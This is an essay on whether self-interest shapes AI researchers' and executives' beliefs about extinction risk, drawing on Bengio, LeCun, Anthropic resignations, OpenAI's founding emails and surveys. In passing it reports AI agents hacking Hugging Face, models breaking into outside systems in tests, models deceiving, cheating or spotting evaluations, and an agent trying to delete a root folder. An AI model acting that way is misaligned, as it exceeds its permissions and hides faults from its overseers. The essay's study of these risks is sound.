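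Hinton had worked part-time at Google for a decade when he resigned in the spring of 2023. CNN reported that he said he left to speak freely about the risks of AI, not to criticise the company. On his account, he changed his mind first and resigned as a result, which would make him unlike a head of safety who loses confidence in her company's sweetener only after leaving. Outsiders can't confirm the order, because he made both changes public at about the same time, and someone already thinking of leaving may find an unwelcome conclusion easier to accept. If he did not feel free to speak at Google, silence from people who still work at such companies is poor evidence that they aren't worried.

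He also told the New York Times that he regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. This is a replacement excuse, which justifies doing harm by saying that someone else would do it anyway. Hinton's wording suggests that the excuse comforted him but didn't quite convince him. His new belief made him regret his greatest achievement, which is some evidence that the belief was not wishful.

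### How well people know their own reasons

Both men explained why they had changed their minds, but Nisbett and Wilson's work on self-report is a reason to be cautious about their explanations. In one of the experiments they described, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it.

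Outsiders who only heard about experiments like this tended to guess the same causes the participants gave, so the participants were probably applying common-sense theories. Because such theories are sometimes correct, a person may give the right cause without having observed it.

This gives little reason to doubt that Bengio read the book in 2019, thought human-level AI was far off, and later revised his estimate. People usually know what they have thought, even if they don't know why, and colleagues or documents can confirm some of it. His claim that pride in his work made him look away is much less certain, because most people would guess that explanation, and he might have given it whether or not it was true. But Bengio spent months reading and arguing about his reasons, whereas the shoppers had only a moment to notice an influence that would never have occurred to them.

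His account has also changed in emphasis. In the 2023 essay, he attributes his change of mind mainly to the chatbots and the new dates, and mentions his 20-month-old grandchild as someone whose future he fears for. In 2026 he told Wiblin that reason alone is too weak to make most people face such a thing, and that love for his children had overcome his urge to look away. Both accounts could be accurate, but he has been telling the story for three years, and it may have become neater than what happened.

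Even Bengio's earlier public position is a little uncertain. Wiblin thought Bengio had told the New York Times in 2019 that fears of losing control were "delusional", but Bengio denied using the word. Wiblin then suggested "ridiculous", perhaps only about the scenario in the Terminator films, and Bengio thought that was right. Bengio begins the essay by correcting a BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work. He says he never told anyone that.

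People tend to trust an admission that makes the speaker look bad. It is reasonable evidence that he isn't lying, but not that he is right about why he believed what he did. Bengio's admission is also convenient for his present view, because if he once dismissed the danger because he wanted to feel good, colleagues who still dismiss it may be doing the same, and their reasons can seem hardly worth answering.

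Wiblin, who shares many of Bengio's worries, objected to this. He said he found it frustrating when critics attributed his beliefs to too much science fiction, and he didn't expect the same kind of remark to persuade anyone on the other side. Bengio agreed that people who want more caution have to answer the arguments against it one by one.

### LeCun's case against extinction risk

Most of LeCun's arguments are not the ones that Bengio gave up. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain. In 2025 he thought this might happen within five to ten years, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, so short timelines don't refute his position.

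LeCun makes his case most fully in a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He begins by arguing that intelligence doesn't entail a desire to dominate, which he thinks belongs to social species. Orangutans, he says, are nearly as clever as humans but lack that desire. He argues that a machine would have it only if someone built it in, and that developers have every incentive to build machines that obey.

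LeCun accepts that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are not controllable. He wants to replace them with systems that find each answer by optimising an objective, which would include guardrails such as obeying people unless that would hurt others. He expects engineers to correct faults in the guardrails as they appear, as they did with jet engines. Decades of refinement, rather than the discovery of a general principle, made jet engines safe enough for passengers to cross an ocean on a plane with only two of them.

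This requires enough time to correct mistakes, and LeCun thinks there will be enough because no single breakthrough will put one system far ahead. New ideas spread quickly between companies, so a malicious AI would face others just as capable. An AI built by a hostile government to manipulate voters, for example, would first have to get past each voter's own AI assistant, which would treat its messages as spam. He thinks the greater danger is that fear will lead governments to restrict AI to a few companies, which would then control most of what people read and hear.

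The argument is stronger than a promise that AI will behave, because it requires only that the mistakes be small enough to survive and that people fix them. Bengio disputes both. He thinks that training AI to imitate people and earn their approval gives it goals that nobody intended, and that current models can often tell when they are being tested, so a serious fault might stay hidden until it was too late to correct. LeCun could answer that these are faults of the language models he wants to replace. But companies are building agents out of language models now, and guardrails in a different design won't make those agents safe.

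박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that current AI was not smart enough to control humanity. He said it mostly reproduced what people already knew, except in mathematics and software. Software is a large exception, because the leading companies want their models to help design the next ones, which Bengio calls the most dangerous bet they are making.

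The comparison with jet engines also depends on how people respond to faults. The shuttle programme learned from every flight too, but its managers came to accept damaged seals. LeCun does at least acknowledge the recent failures. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, he said the isolated environments meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he nevertheless had "zero concerns" about such incidents, because he thought they were entirely preventable. In April he had told an audience at Brown University (2026) that agents unable to predict the results of their actions might be dangerous. He evidently expects accidents, but ones that engineers can fix.

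### The same chatbots, different conclusions

Bengio and Hinton had as much to protect as LeCun did, and they changed their minds, so a wish to protect his life's work is not enough to explain why he didn't. TIME's *Yann LeCun* reports that he called fears of extinction "preposterous" while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He has since left, and by late 2026 he was executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs and a professor at New York University. He kept his opinion after leaving, so Meta's salary probably wasn't the reason for it, though he still has a large stake in AI.

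The three may also have disagreed about ChatGPT because they started with different theories of intelligence. LeCun was surprised at how well predicting text worked, but he thinks the hard part is understanding the physical world, and that learning from video is much harder than learning from text. A fluent chatbot was therefore weaker evidence to him than to Bengio and Hinton that human-level AI was near.

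Suppose two researchers each start with a 10% estimate of the chance that the methods behind ChatGPT will reach human level if developers simply make the systems bigger. The first thinks a chatbot as fluent as ChatGPT is ten times as likely to appear if bigger systems will reach human level as if they won't. The second regards language as the easy part and thinks it is only one and a half times as likely. By Bayes' rule, seeing ChatGPT should raise the first researcher's estimate to 53% and the second's to 14%. They can disagree this much without wishful thinking, though it could have influenced how strong each thought the evidence was.

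Bengio and LeCun also seem to differ on what to do when nobody is sure. Bengio compares the debate to one in 1939 between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, over what Fermi thought was a 10% chance of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi thought being cautious meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Bengio sides with Szilard and told Wiblin that even a 1% chance of disaster was unacceptable. He might still ask for precautions, then, even if LeCun persuaded him that AI would probably turn out fine.

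LeCun attributes his opponents' views to their motives. In May 2026 he said that the heads of AI companies "have a vested interest" in making their products sound powerful, according to Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026). He told Forlini that people in AI safety usually have an agenda and that some suffer from "paranoia". These claims need the same kind of evidence as the claim that he is protecting his own reputation. Even with that evidence, he would still have to answer his opponents' arguments.

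### Bengio's second change of mind

Bengio has since become more certain that the dangers are real, but also more hopeful about one of them. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, and 100 experts contributed to its 2026 edition. He and his colleagues had already published an update in October 2025 because they thought the field was moving too fast for one report a year. In early 2026 he told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*) that some concerns had been only theoretical until the past year, but that researchers were now starting to see evidence for them. Some models had shown early signs of deception and cheating. When asked whether anyone would solve the problem of controlling AI in time, he said, "I really don't know."

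Yet in January 2026 Bengio told Goldman (2026) that his own new research had improved his outlook "by a big margin". At LawZero, an organisation he founded, he was developing what he calls Scientist AI, a system that developers would train to estimate how likely statements are to be true, rather than to imitate or please people. By April he saw a way to prevent AI from escaping control by accident, and thought it more likely that a small group of people would use AI to set up a worldwide dictatorship.

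Bengio has reasons to want this to be right. The idea is his, and LawZero had raised about $35 million and was looking for much more. Anyone who suspects LeCun of wishful thinking because of his career should be equally suspicious of Bengio. He cites eight months of mathematical work on the conditions under which the system would be safe, which is a reason that doesn't depend on his wishes. But he had not yet published the mathematics when he spoke to Wiblin. Critics doubted that the guarantees would hold in practice, or that the system would be ready in time to matter.

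LeCun says researchers should publish their work because otherwise they can fool themselves. He says he has seen ideas in company laboratories come to look amazing because nobody challenged them. Once Bengio publishes his proofs, other mathematicians can check them without having to know what he hoped to find.

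## AI company staff who say their work could cause human extinction

Senior people at some of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems say that AI threatens human survival, yet they continue to build it. They announce the danger, so they can't be hiding it from themselves, as the shuttle's managers may have done. If motivated reasoning misleads them, it is probably about their own part in the danger. For example, a researcher may be too ready to believe that someone worse would take her place, or that her company will stop in time.

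### Jacob Coxon and his colleagues

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote online that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. As Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but felt they had to build superintelligence first because they expected no other company to act responsibly.

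Coxon also wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

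Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on the oversight of AI, wrote that developers can't program an AI to behave as they would like and have only methods that "nudge AIs towards better behavior". To the extent that they have a plan, it is to make AIs good enough at alignment to align their successors better than people can align today's models. Developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing against less responsible companies. Marks said he stays because he hopes his safety research will make extinction less likely.

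Hubinger's figure doesn't fully support Coxon's wording. The end of the decade was only about four years away, and a 10% chance over ten years could mean a much smaller chance over four. The figure itself isn't unusual. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, and at 10% when asked about losing control of advanced AI. People were surprised because someone in Hubinger's job said it about his own employer's work.

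Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." At NASA, by contrast, managers gave far lower estimates of the risk than engineers did. Senior staff at AI companies have more money and pride at stake than their juniors, so if motivated reasoning were shaping their views, one would expect them to be less concerned. But this is one employee's impression, and it has a simple explanation at Anthropic, which was founded by people worried about AI.

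The simplest reading of the evidence is that Hubinger, Marks and many of their colleagues believe what they say about the danger, although critics have called such warnings marketing or a bid for favourable regulation. People who exaggerated their fears in public would presumably be calmer in private, but Coxon describes staff as more frightened in private. Axios reporters who had talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months also found them increasingly frightened. However, Coxon had a case to make, and talking to a journalist isn't quite private.

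### The case for staying in the race

The reason that Marks gives and Coxon rejects could be correct. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence. If the most careful one dropped out, the others would carry on, and those that don't take the danger seriously would gladly hire its researchers. If it stays, it may build superintelligence first. It can also study the strongest models for dangerous behaviour and develop safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy, and governments will listen to it because it matters commercially.

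*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique on the forum LessWrong, includes several of these points among the best arguments on Anthropic's side. CA23 infers from the company's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, stop there and use up its lead over its rivals on alignment research, and then go on to superintelligence.

A simple calculation shows what has to be true for staying to reduce the danger. It needs four quantities:

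- r is the chance of catastrophe if the careful company drops out.
- c is the chance of catastrophe if the careful company stays and builds the technology first.
- r′ is the chance of catastrophe if the careful company stays but a rival builds it first.
- q is the chance that the careful company, if it stays, gets there before its rivals.

Staying makes a catastrophe less likely if

q × c + (1 − q) × r′ < r

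Suppose the risk is 25% if the company drops out and 15% if it wins, and it has a 30% chance of winning. If its presence has no effect on its rivals, the risk if one of them wins is still 25%, and staying lowers the overall risk from 25% to 22%. If the rivals copy its safety measures and their risk falls to 20%, the overall risk drops to 18.5%. But suppose an extra competitor makes everyone hurry, which raises the careful company's own risk to 20% and its rivals' to 30%. The overall risk is then 27%, and the company has made the world more dangerous even though it is still much safer than its rivals.

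So Anthropic must be much more careful than its rivals, and it must not speed up the race by much. It must also be willing to fall behind for the sake of caution, or c will be no lower than r. And there must be no better option outside the comparison, such as an agreement under which every company slows down.

CA23 thinks that Anthropic's models are obviously better behaved than OpenAI's and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' practices. But models from both companies broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. CA23 also expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead to use for alignment research when the time comes. That is very little time for a problem that Anthropic's own head of alignment science says the company has no plan for solving.

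In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes joining Anthropic in October 2024, rising to lead a research infrastructure team, and leaving about two years later. Zarkesh argues that the company has sped up the AI race by advancing the state of the art and by pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself. Chinese developers have also learned from Anthropic's models through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

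Zarkesh also says that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making AI more capable at all. It later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing toward self-improving AI as desirable. It has also removed a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. Each step may have been reasonable given what rivals were doing, but a company that has repeatedly found reasons to continue is less convincing when its plan depends on stopping in time.

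### Thinking badly of rivals

The race argument depends heavily on r, the risk if the other companies are left to themselves. Nobody can measure r, so what people want to believe can easily influence their estimates. Zarkesh thinks this has happened at Anthropic, whose staff have an incentive to stay pessimistic about OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, because a more charitable view would make their own work harder to justify on safety grounds. Coxon similarly told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help justify pushing ahead (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

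This self-serving belief is unusual because it is pessimistic. A Thiokol manager who wanted to launch had a motive to think well of the seals, while an Anthropic researcher who wants to keep her job has a motive to think badly of other people. Her belief resembles the "twisted" self-deception of the jealous husband, but her pessimism comforts her. Akerlof and Dickens's worker denied a danger to avoid being afraid, while Zarkesh's colleagues accept the fear and avoid something closer to guilt. Zarkesh writes that it is "extraordinarily uncomfortable" for people who think of themselves as altruists to consider that their work may do harm.

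Zarkesh admits to reasoning this way too, and says the extent of it became clear only after leaving. This fits the pattern of a belief fading once the job that supported it is gone. But Zarkesh had doubts before resigning, and then spent three months talking to hundreds of people at other companies and elsewhere, so new evidence may also explain the change. People who give up a good job also have a motive to believe they were right to leave.

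A better test would be whether Anthropic's employees become less sure about staying when a rival such as OpenAI becomes more careful. This weakens the argument for racing against the rival but doesn't change the pay, so employees who stay because of the argument should have more doubts about staying. Zarkesh says that seeing competitors come to share Anthropic's concerns had this effect, but nobody has asked a large number of the company's employees.

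In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the writer and researcher Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) says he isn't sure whether it is moral to build a deadly technology because one can do it more safely than the competition. But he is sure that anyone who does so has a duty to do everything in their power to change the circumstances that force the choice. Outsiders can look at how hard people work to end the race for evidence of whether they sincerely regret it or are using it as an excuse.

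Soares thinks that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fails the test. When Anderson Cooper asked him in September 2026 whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject, in Soares's account. That was evasive, but it seems unlikely that he was concealing his opinion, since a year earlier he had told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). According to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), he also said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI might be necessary, while Amodei wanted to slow development without halting it.

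### Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence would kill everyone. If they are right, the people racing to build it are working toward their own deaths. In *Making Sense of the Death Race* (2025), they try to explain why people do this, starting with the cynical answer. A researcher at OpenAI may think that the world will probably end whether or not she works there, so she might as well have the salary and the status. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is part of the reason, but don't think it is the biggest factor at most companies. They offer three other explanations, which could all be true.

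One explanation for why people keep doing work they say could cause human extinction is that their field has got used to enormous risks. Engineers aim for a less than 1 in 100,000 chance that a bridge will fail seriously within fifty years, whereas Amodei has calmly put the chance of a catastrophe for civilisation at 10 to 25%. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with anaesthesia. For more than two decades, it killed between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000, and anaesthetists seem to have accepted this because it compared well with the rest of medicine. In the 1980s they adopted simple monitoring standards and cut the death rate by a factor of a hundred. Getting used to risk in this way looks much like the normalization of deviance at NASA.

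The comparison with bridges, though, leaves out what happens if the builder refuses. If an engineer refuses to build an unsafe bridge, there is no bridge and nobody dies on it. Amodei thinks that if his company refused, others would build the technology anyway, so he is comparing 25% with the risk without Anthropic, not with zero. He may be wrong, but his willingness to work under such odds doesn't show that they have stopped bothering him. A bridge engineer's figure also comes from measurements and calculations, while a researcher who says 10% may mean little more than that nobody knows. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, correctly, that a rough guess can be too low as easily as too high.

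Yudkowsky and Soares's next explanation is optimism. Founders of new companies tend to overestimate their chances, and clever people become attached to ideas they can't easily test. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a contractor who has never built a bridge, dismisses every warning letter from engineers, and puts the chance of running into trouble at 20% at worst. They think the estimates from AI companies sound like that. Perhaps they do, but Yudkowsky and Soares must show that the estimates are wrong before explaining the error. Someone who thinks alignment is hard but manageable will regard 20% as a sensible estimate that needs no psychological explanation. The psychological argument therefore depends on the technical argument in their book and can't support it.

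The last explanation Yudkowsky and Soares give is that many people in the field don't fully believe their own warnings. What people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they expect to happen can all differ. In 2015, shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there will be great companies". Yudkowsky and Soares see no grief or horror in that sentence, and they doubt that anyone who said it was picturing his friends dead.

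Here they say openly that they are guessing. They write "we suspect" when they claim that executives in 2015 never really imagined ending the world. They offer as "our guess" that some of these people wanted to sound visionary and feared looking stupid if they dismissed the danger. They add "Or so we guess" to the claim that researchers who now say China would otherwise get there first adopted that reason because it sounds right. They do have some firsthand evidence, because they talked to many of the founders beforehand and know that the founders had heard the arguments.

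Yudkowsky and Soares are less guarded when they say that people who genuinely understood the threat "simply didn't start AI companies". This is hard to test, since they would probably take the founding of a company as proof that the founder hadn't understood. Calm speech is also weak evidence of disbelief, since surgeons talk calmly about operations that may kill their patients. And by 2026, the feeling that Yudkowsky and Soares expect from people who believe the warnings was no longer missing at AI companies. Marks wrote that many staff there "desperately want to slow down".

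### "It's happening anyway"

When he resigned, Coxon asked researchers still working at AI companies, including his former colleagues, whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". People who use this replacement excuse claim only that their taking part makes no difference, whereas those who make the race argument claim that a careful company makes things better by taking part. Elon Musk used the replacement excuse in 2025 to explain why he had stopped "dragging my feet" and started an AI company after years of warning about the danger. He said that it was happening whether he did it or not, and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator.

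Economists have used mice to test how much the excuse affects behaviour. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people 10 euros to let a laboratory mouse die. The mice were surplus animals, and if someone refused the money, the researchers paid for the mouse to live out its life. Of the people who decided alone, 46% took the money. In a market with several buyers and sellers, about 76% of sellers were willing to let a mouse die for 10 euros or less. But people in a market also bargain, share the blame and see what others do, so the experiment couldn't show how much of the increase came from the thought that someone else would make the deal.

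Falk, Thomas Neuber and Szech tested the effect of that thought on its own in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). Some people again decided alone about one mouse. Others decided at the same time in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if even one member took the money, so one person's refusal could save the mice only if the other seven refused too. Significantly more people took the money in groups than alone. Falk and colleagues found the same effect when they replaced the mice with a charity, and it grew when people went through the experiment a second time.

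If 46% of people would take the money, the chance that seven others all refuse is just over 1%, so a person who refuses will almost certainly give up 10 euros without saving any mice. If the other seven do all refuse, though, her refusal saves eight mice instead of one. On average, she saves about a tenth of a mouse, so the excuse makes her choice matter much less but doesn't make it meaningless.

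The people in groups didn't need to deceive themselves, since they were mostly right that refusing would be futile. To check whether they had exaggerated how many others would take the money, Falk and colleagues asked people who had no decision to make how likely a group member was to be decisive. These answers supported those of the participants. The experiment therefore shows that a true belief about replacement makes people more willing to do harm, but it doesn't show that people invent the belief.

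An AI researcher can invent it more easily, because she can't count the other people in her group or work out what they will do. The stakes are also far larger. Suppose one researcher's departure would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million, which she might well call no difference. With more than eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving over 8,000 lives on average. By the same arithmetic, Marks would be right to stay if his safety research reduced the risk by even one in a million.

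Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir studied the excuse that someone else would do it anyway in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023). In their experiments, people were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could otherwise do so in their place, provided there was no social norm against the act. Where people generally agreed that the act was immoral, the chance that someone else would do it made no clear difference.

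If this carries over to AI, the excuse should appeal most while people disagree about whether building superintelligence is wrong, as they do now. Inside the companies, the work brings admiration as well as pay, and many who do it believe they are protecting humanity. A resignation like Coxon's might matter more for its effect on what his former colleagues consider acceptable than for the loss of one researcher, whom his employer can replace.

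People sometimes use the race argument and the replacement excuse together, although the two are hard to reconcile. A company with enough influence to make AI safer probably also has enough to make it arrive sooner. Someone who thinks her company has a large influence for good and a negligible one for harm needs a reason for the difference other than wanting to keep working there.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

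Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the talk about China is a rationalization, because nobody at OpenAI gave that reason at the start. In 2024 Musk, who had helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, sued the company, Altman, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of betraying its charitable mission. The case made public many of the founders' early emails and part of Brockman's diary, so it is possible to check what they said at the time.

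On May 25, 2015, more than six months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He added that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a project modeled on the Manhattan Project, and Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. A month later, Altman wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

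Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the original rival was not China. But the belief that someone worse would otherwise build AI predates OpenAI, which is evidence against the idea that the founders made it up later to excuse what they had already done. They kept the same argument when the rival changed. That might be because the argument is sound and the competition changed, or because Altman wanted to build AI all along and could always find a rival to justify it. His email from before the company was founded doesn't show which explanation is right, since he may already have wanted to build AI when he wrote it.

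Altman also had a reason to put it that way to Musk, whose money and reputation he wanted for the project. Musk was already afraid of what Google might do with AI, and had fallen out with its co-founder Larry Page over whether it would matter if machines replaced people. Midgley's private letter to an oil company had the same weakness as evidence, because he was writing to a customer. Altman said similar things in public, which strengthens the evidence that he meant what he told Musk. Earlier in 2015 he had written that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

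Another email suggests that the founders worried about each other's motives in 2017, when they were negotiating with Musk about turning OpenAI into a business. Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid a dictatorship by whoever controlled advanced AI, so it would be a bad idea to set up a structure in which he could become the dictator. In the same message, they asked Altman whether advanced AI was truly his primary motivation.

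Brockman's diary from the same autumn is the most personal of these records, and Musk's lawyers relied heavily on it. In one entry he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In another he wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the non-profit from Musk and convert it without him. He also wrote that he could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because if three months later they turned it into a b-corp (a company with a social purpose that can still pay its owners), "then it was a lie."

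A diary is some of the best evidence of what its writer thought, since he wasn't trying to persuade anyone else. These entries show that Brockman wanted to be very rich and that he saw the risk of misleading Musk about the company's structure, but not what he thought about the danger of AI. He could have wanted a billion dollars and also believed that OpenAI would make AI safer, and both the money and the mission gave its founders a reason to raise more capital. To show that wanting money affected his beliefs about risk, we would need something like an entry in which he raised a doubt about safety and dropped it because of the money.

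OpenAI won because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had brought his claims too late. The jurors didn't have to decide whether OpenAI's founders had broken their promises or whether they had been honest with themselves about extinction, so the verdict isn't evidence on either question.

### What sincerity costs

Coxon probably believed his own warning, because he gave up Anthropic shares by leaving when he did. Staff must stay for six months before they own any, and he left after four, though the company might soon be worth $2 trillion. He told Axios that without shares he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He kept his shares in OpenAI, but his posts criticised OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic.

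That is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but not that he was right. By his own account, he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He expected it to, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He had also worked there too briefly for much of his pride to depend on the company, which would have made leaving easier for him than for a founder.

Other resignations are harder to interpret. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left in February 2026. The Decoder quotes his letter, in which he said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, the company and society. The letter suggests that he was unhappy with compromises, but it gives little basis for inferring an estimate of extinction risk.

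Those who stay aren't necessarily less sincere. While their employer was preparing to sell shares to the public, Hubinger and Marks criticised its prospects of controlling its own technology, which most companies would not welcome. Marks's reason for staying is also more plausible than it would be from someone in Coxon's old job, because he works on safety rather than on making models more capable. But an employee may stay for a good reason or because it is comfortable, and she behaves the same way in either case. If she owns shares, she has a great deal to lose by concluding that the company should stop, and she can't easily tell which reason is keeping her there.

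Employees risk much less by signing a letter than by resigning. In July 2026, AI company employees asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" the development of AI. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,100 signatories, and a later count was above 1,300. They included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, so an ordinary employee hardly risked her job by signing. The signatories also asked for something that would slow every company down, so none of their employers would fall behind.

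The letter is still relevant to Soares's test. People who say they are racing only because others are should want a way to stop together, and these people asked for one. If most of them had refused to support any common limit, the race argument would have looked like an excuse. We can't tell from the letter how they would respond to a particular limit that hurt their own company more than its rivals.

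OpenAI has since made what may be a bigger sacrifice by publishing its models' perplexity losses, which companies guard closely. These figures measure how badly a model predicts text, and so indicate how good its basic training is. Zarkesh calls the publication "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate, and because companies that want to slow down together need some shared measure of progress. Zarkesh also points out that OpenAI may expect to do well under a limit based on this measure.

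Anthropic's most expensive gesture so far has been to delay pretraining its next model. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had put it off by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Zarkesh, who doubts that Anthropic has been good for the world, gives the company a lot of credit for the delay, for letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and for moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

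The delay will probably not do much by itself. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models how AI might develop, estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the six weeks. Amodei may still have been serious, because a company can give up a lot and achieve little. How much Anthropic gives up depends on why the effect is small. If the reason is that rivals won't wait, Anthropic may lose weeks to them, which is a real sacrifice. If the reason is that its smaller experiments continue in the meantime and it can soon catch up, it has given up much less than the six weeks suggest.

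## Whether opinions on AI risk follow interests, including among those who warn

If money and careers shape what people believe about AI, groups with different interests should hold different beliefs. A researcher at an AI company would gain most if AI turned out to be powerful and safe, so she would expect more from it than other people do, fear it less, and be slow to notice harms that her employer would have to pay to prevent. A university researcher has a weaker version of the same interest, because her career also depends on the field. A safety researcher's work matters only if the danger is real, so she would see more danger than either.

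A survey could find that opinions on AI risk match people's interests without showing that interest caused the opinions. AI researchers, like the engineers at the nuclear power station, know more than the public and chose their own work, and either difference could also explain their opinions. Surveys can give stronger evidence against the theory, because interest can't easily explain why a group gives the answer it has least reason to want.

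### Four thousand AI researchers and the public

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London emailed a survey to nearly 100,000 people who had posted AI papers online. The team analysed 4,260 replies, more than three quarters of them from people at universities and research organisations. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers with 2023 surveys of the British public.

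9% of the researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. But the two groups disagreed mainly about the benefits. Fewer than 1% of researchers said that AI could not improve people's lives, while 36% of the public did. When they chose from a list of possible harms, both groups put the same three at the top: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Researchers who wanted to defend their field would have had reason to play these harms down. The researchers may see more benefits because they want to, or because they know more about what AI can do.

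Comparing researchers at companies with those at universities is more useful, since both know the technology. Company researchers were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Hardly any of them named environmental damage as their main worry, compared with 2% at universities. Both results fit the theory that people's interests drive their beliefs. However, company researchers were also more likely to name hype or job losses. And they were almost as likely as academics (43% versus 47%) to think AI companies should need explicit permission from creators to train models on their text and images, a rule that would cost those companies a great deal.

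The survey's best-known result is that only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. Another 4% named the problem of aligning or controlling it. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in public debate. But the question measured what people worry about most, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The result is therefore compatible with the 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance at about 5%. The 3% result is also more than two years old.

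Interests may affect which risks people pay attention to more than which risks they would deny if asked. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 developers at IBM who were building AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The developers spoke readily about dangers to their own products. One said that the company's security team had caught an agent trying to find and delete the root folder, which holds everything else on a computer. They gave less thought to job losses and users' privacy. Developers gave priority to a risk when it threatened the product's performance, its adoption or a client's needs, and they hesitated over remedies that would delay the product or make it less valuable.

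These developers could accept that AI would affect jobs and still consider it somebody else's responsibility. A survey on whether AI threatens jobs might have found them as worried as anyone else.

### Safety researchers compared with everyone else

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 experts more directly about catastrophe. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of one.) Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. The table shows the average ratings.

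| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

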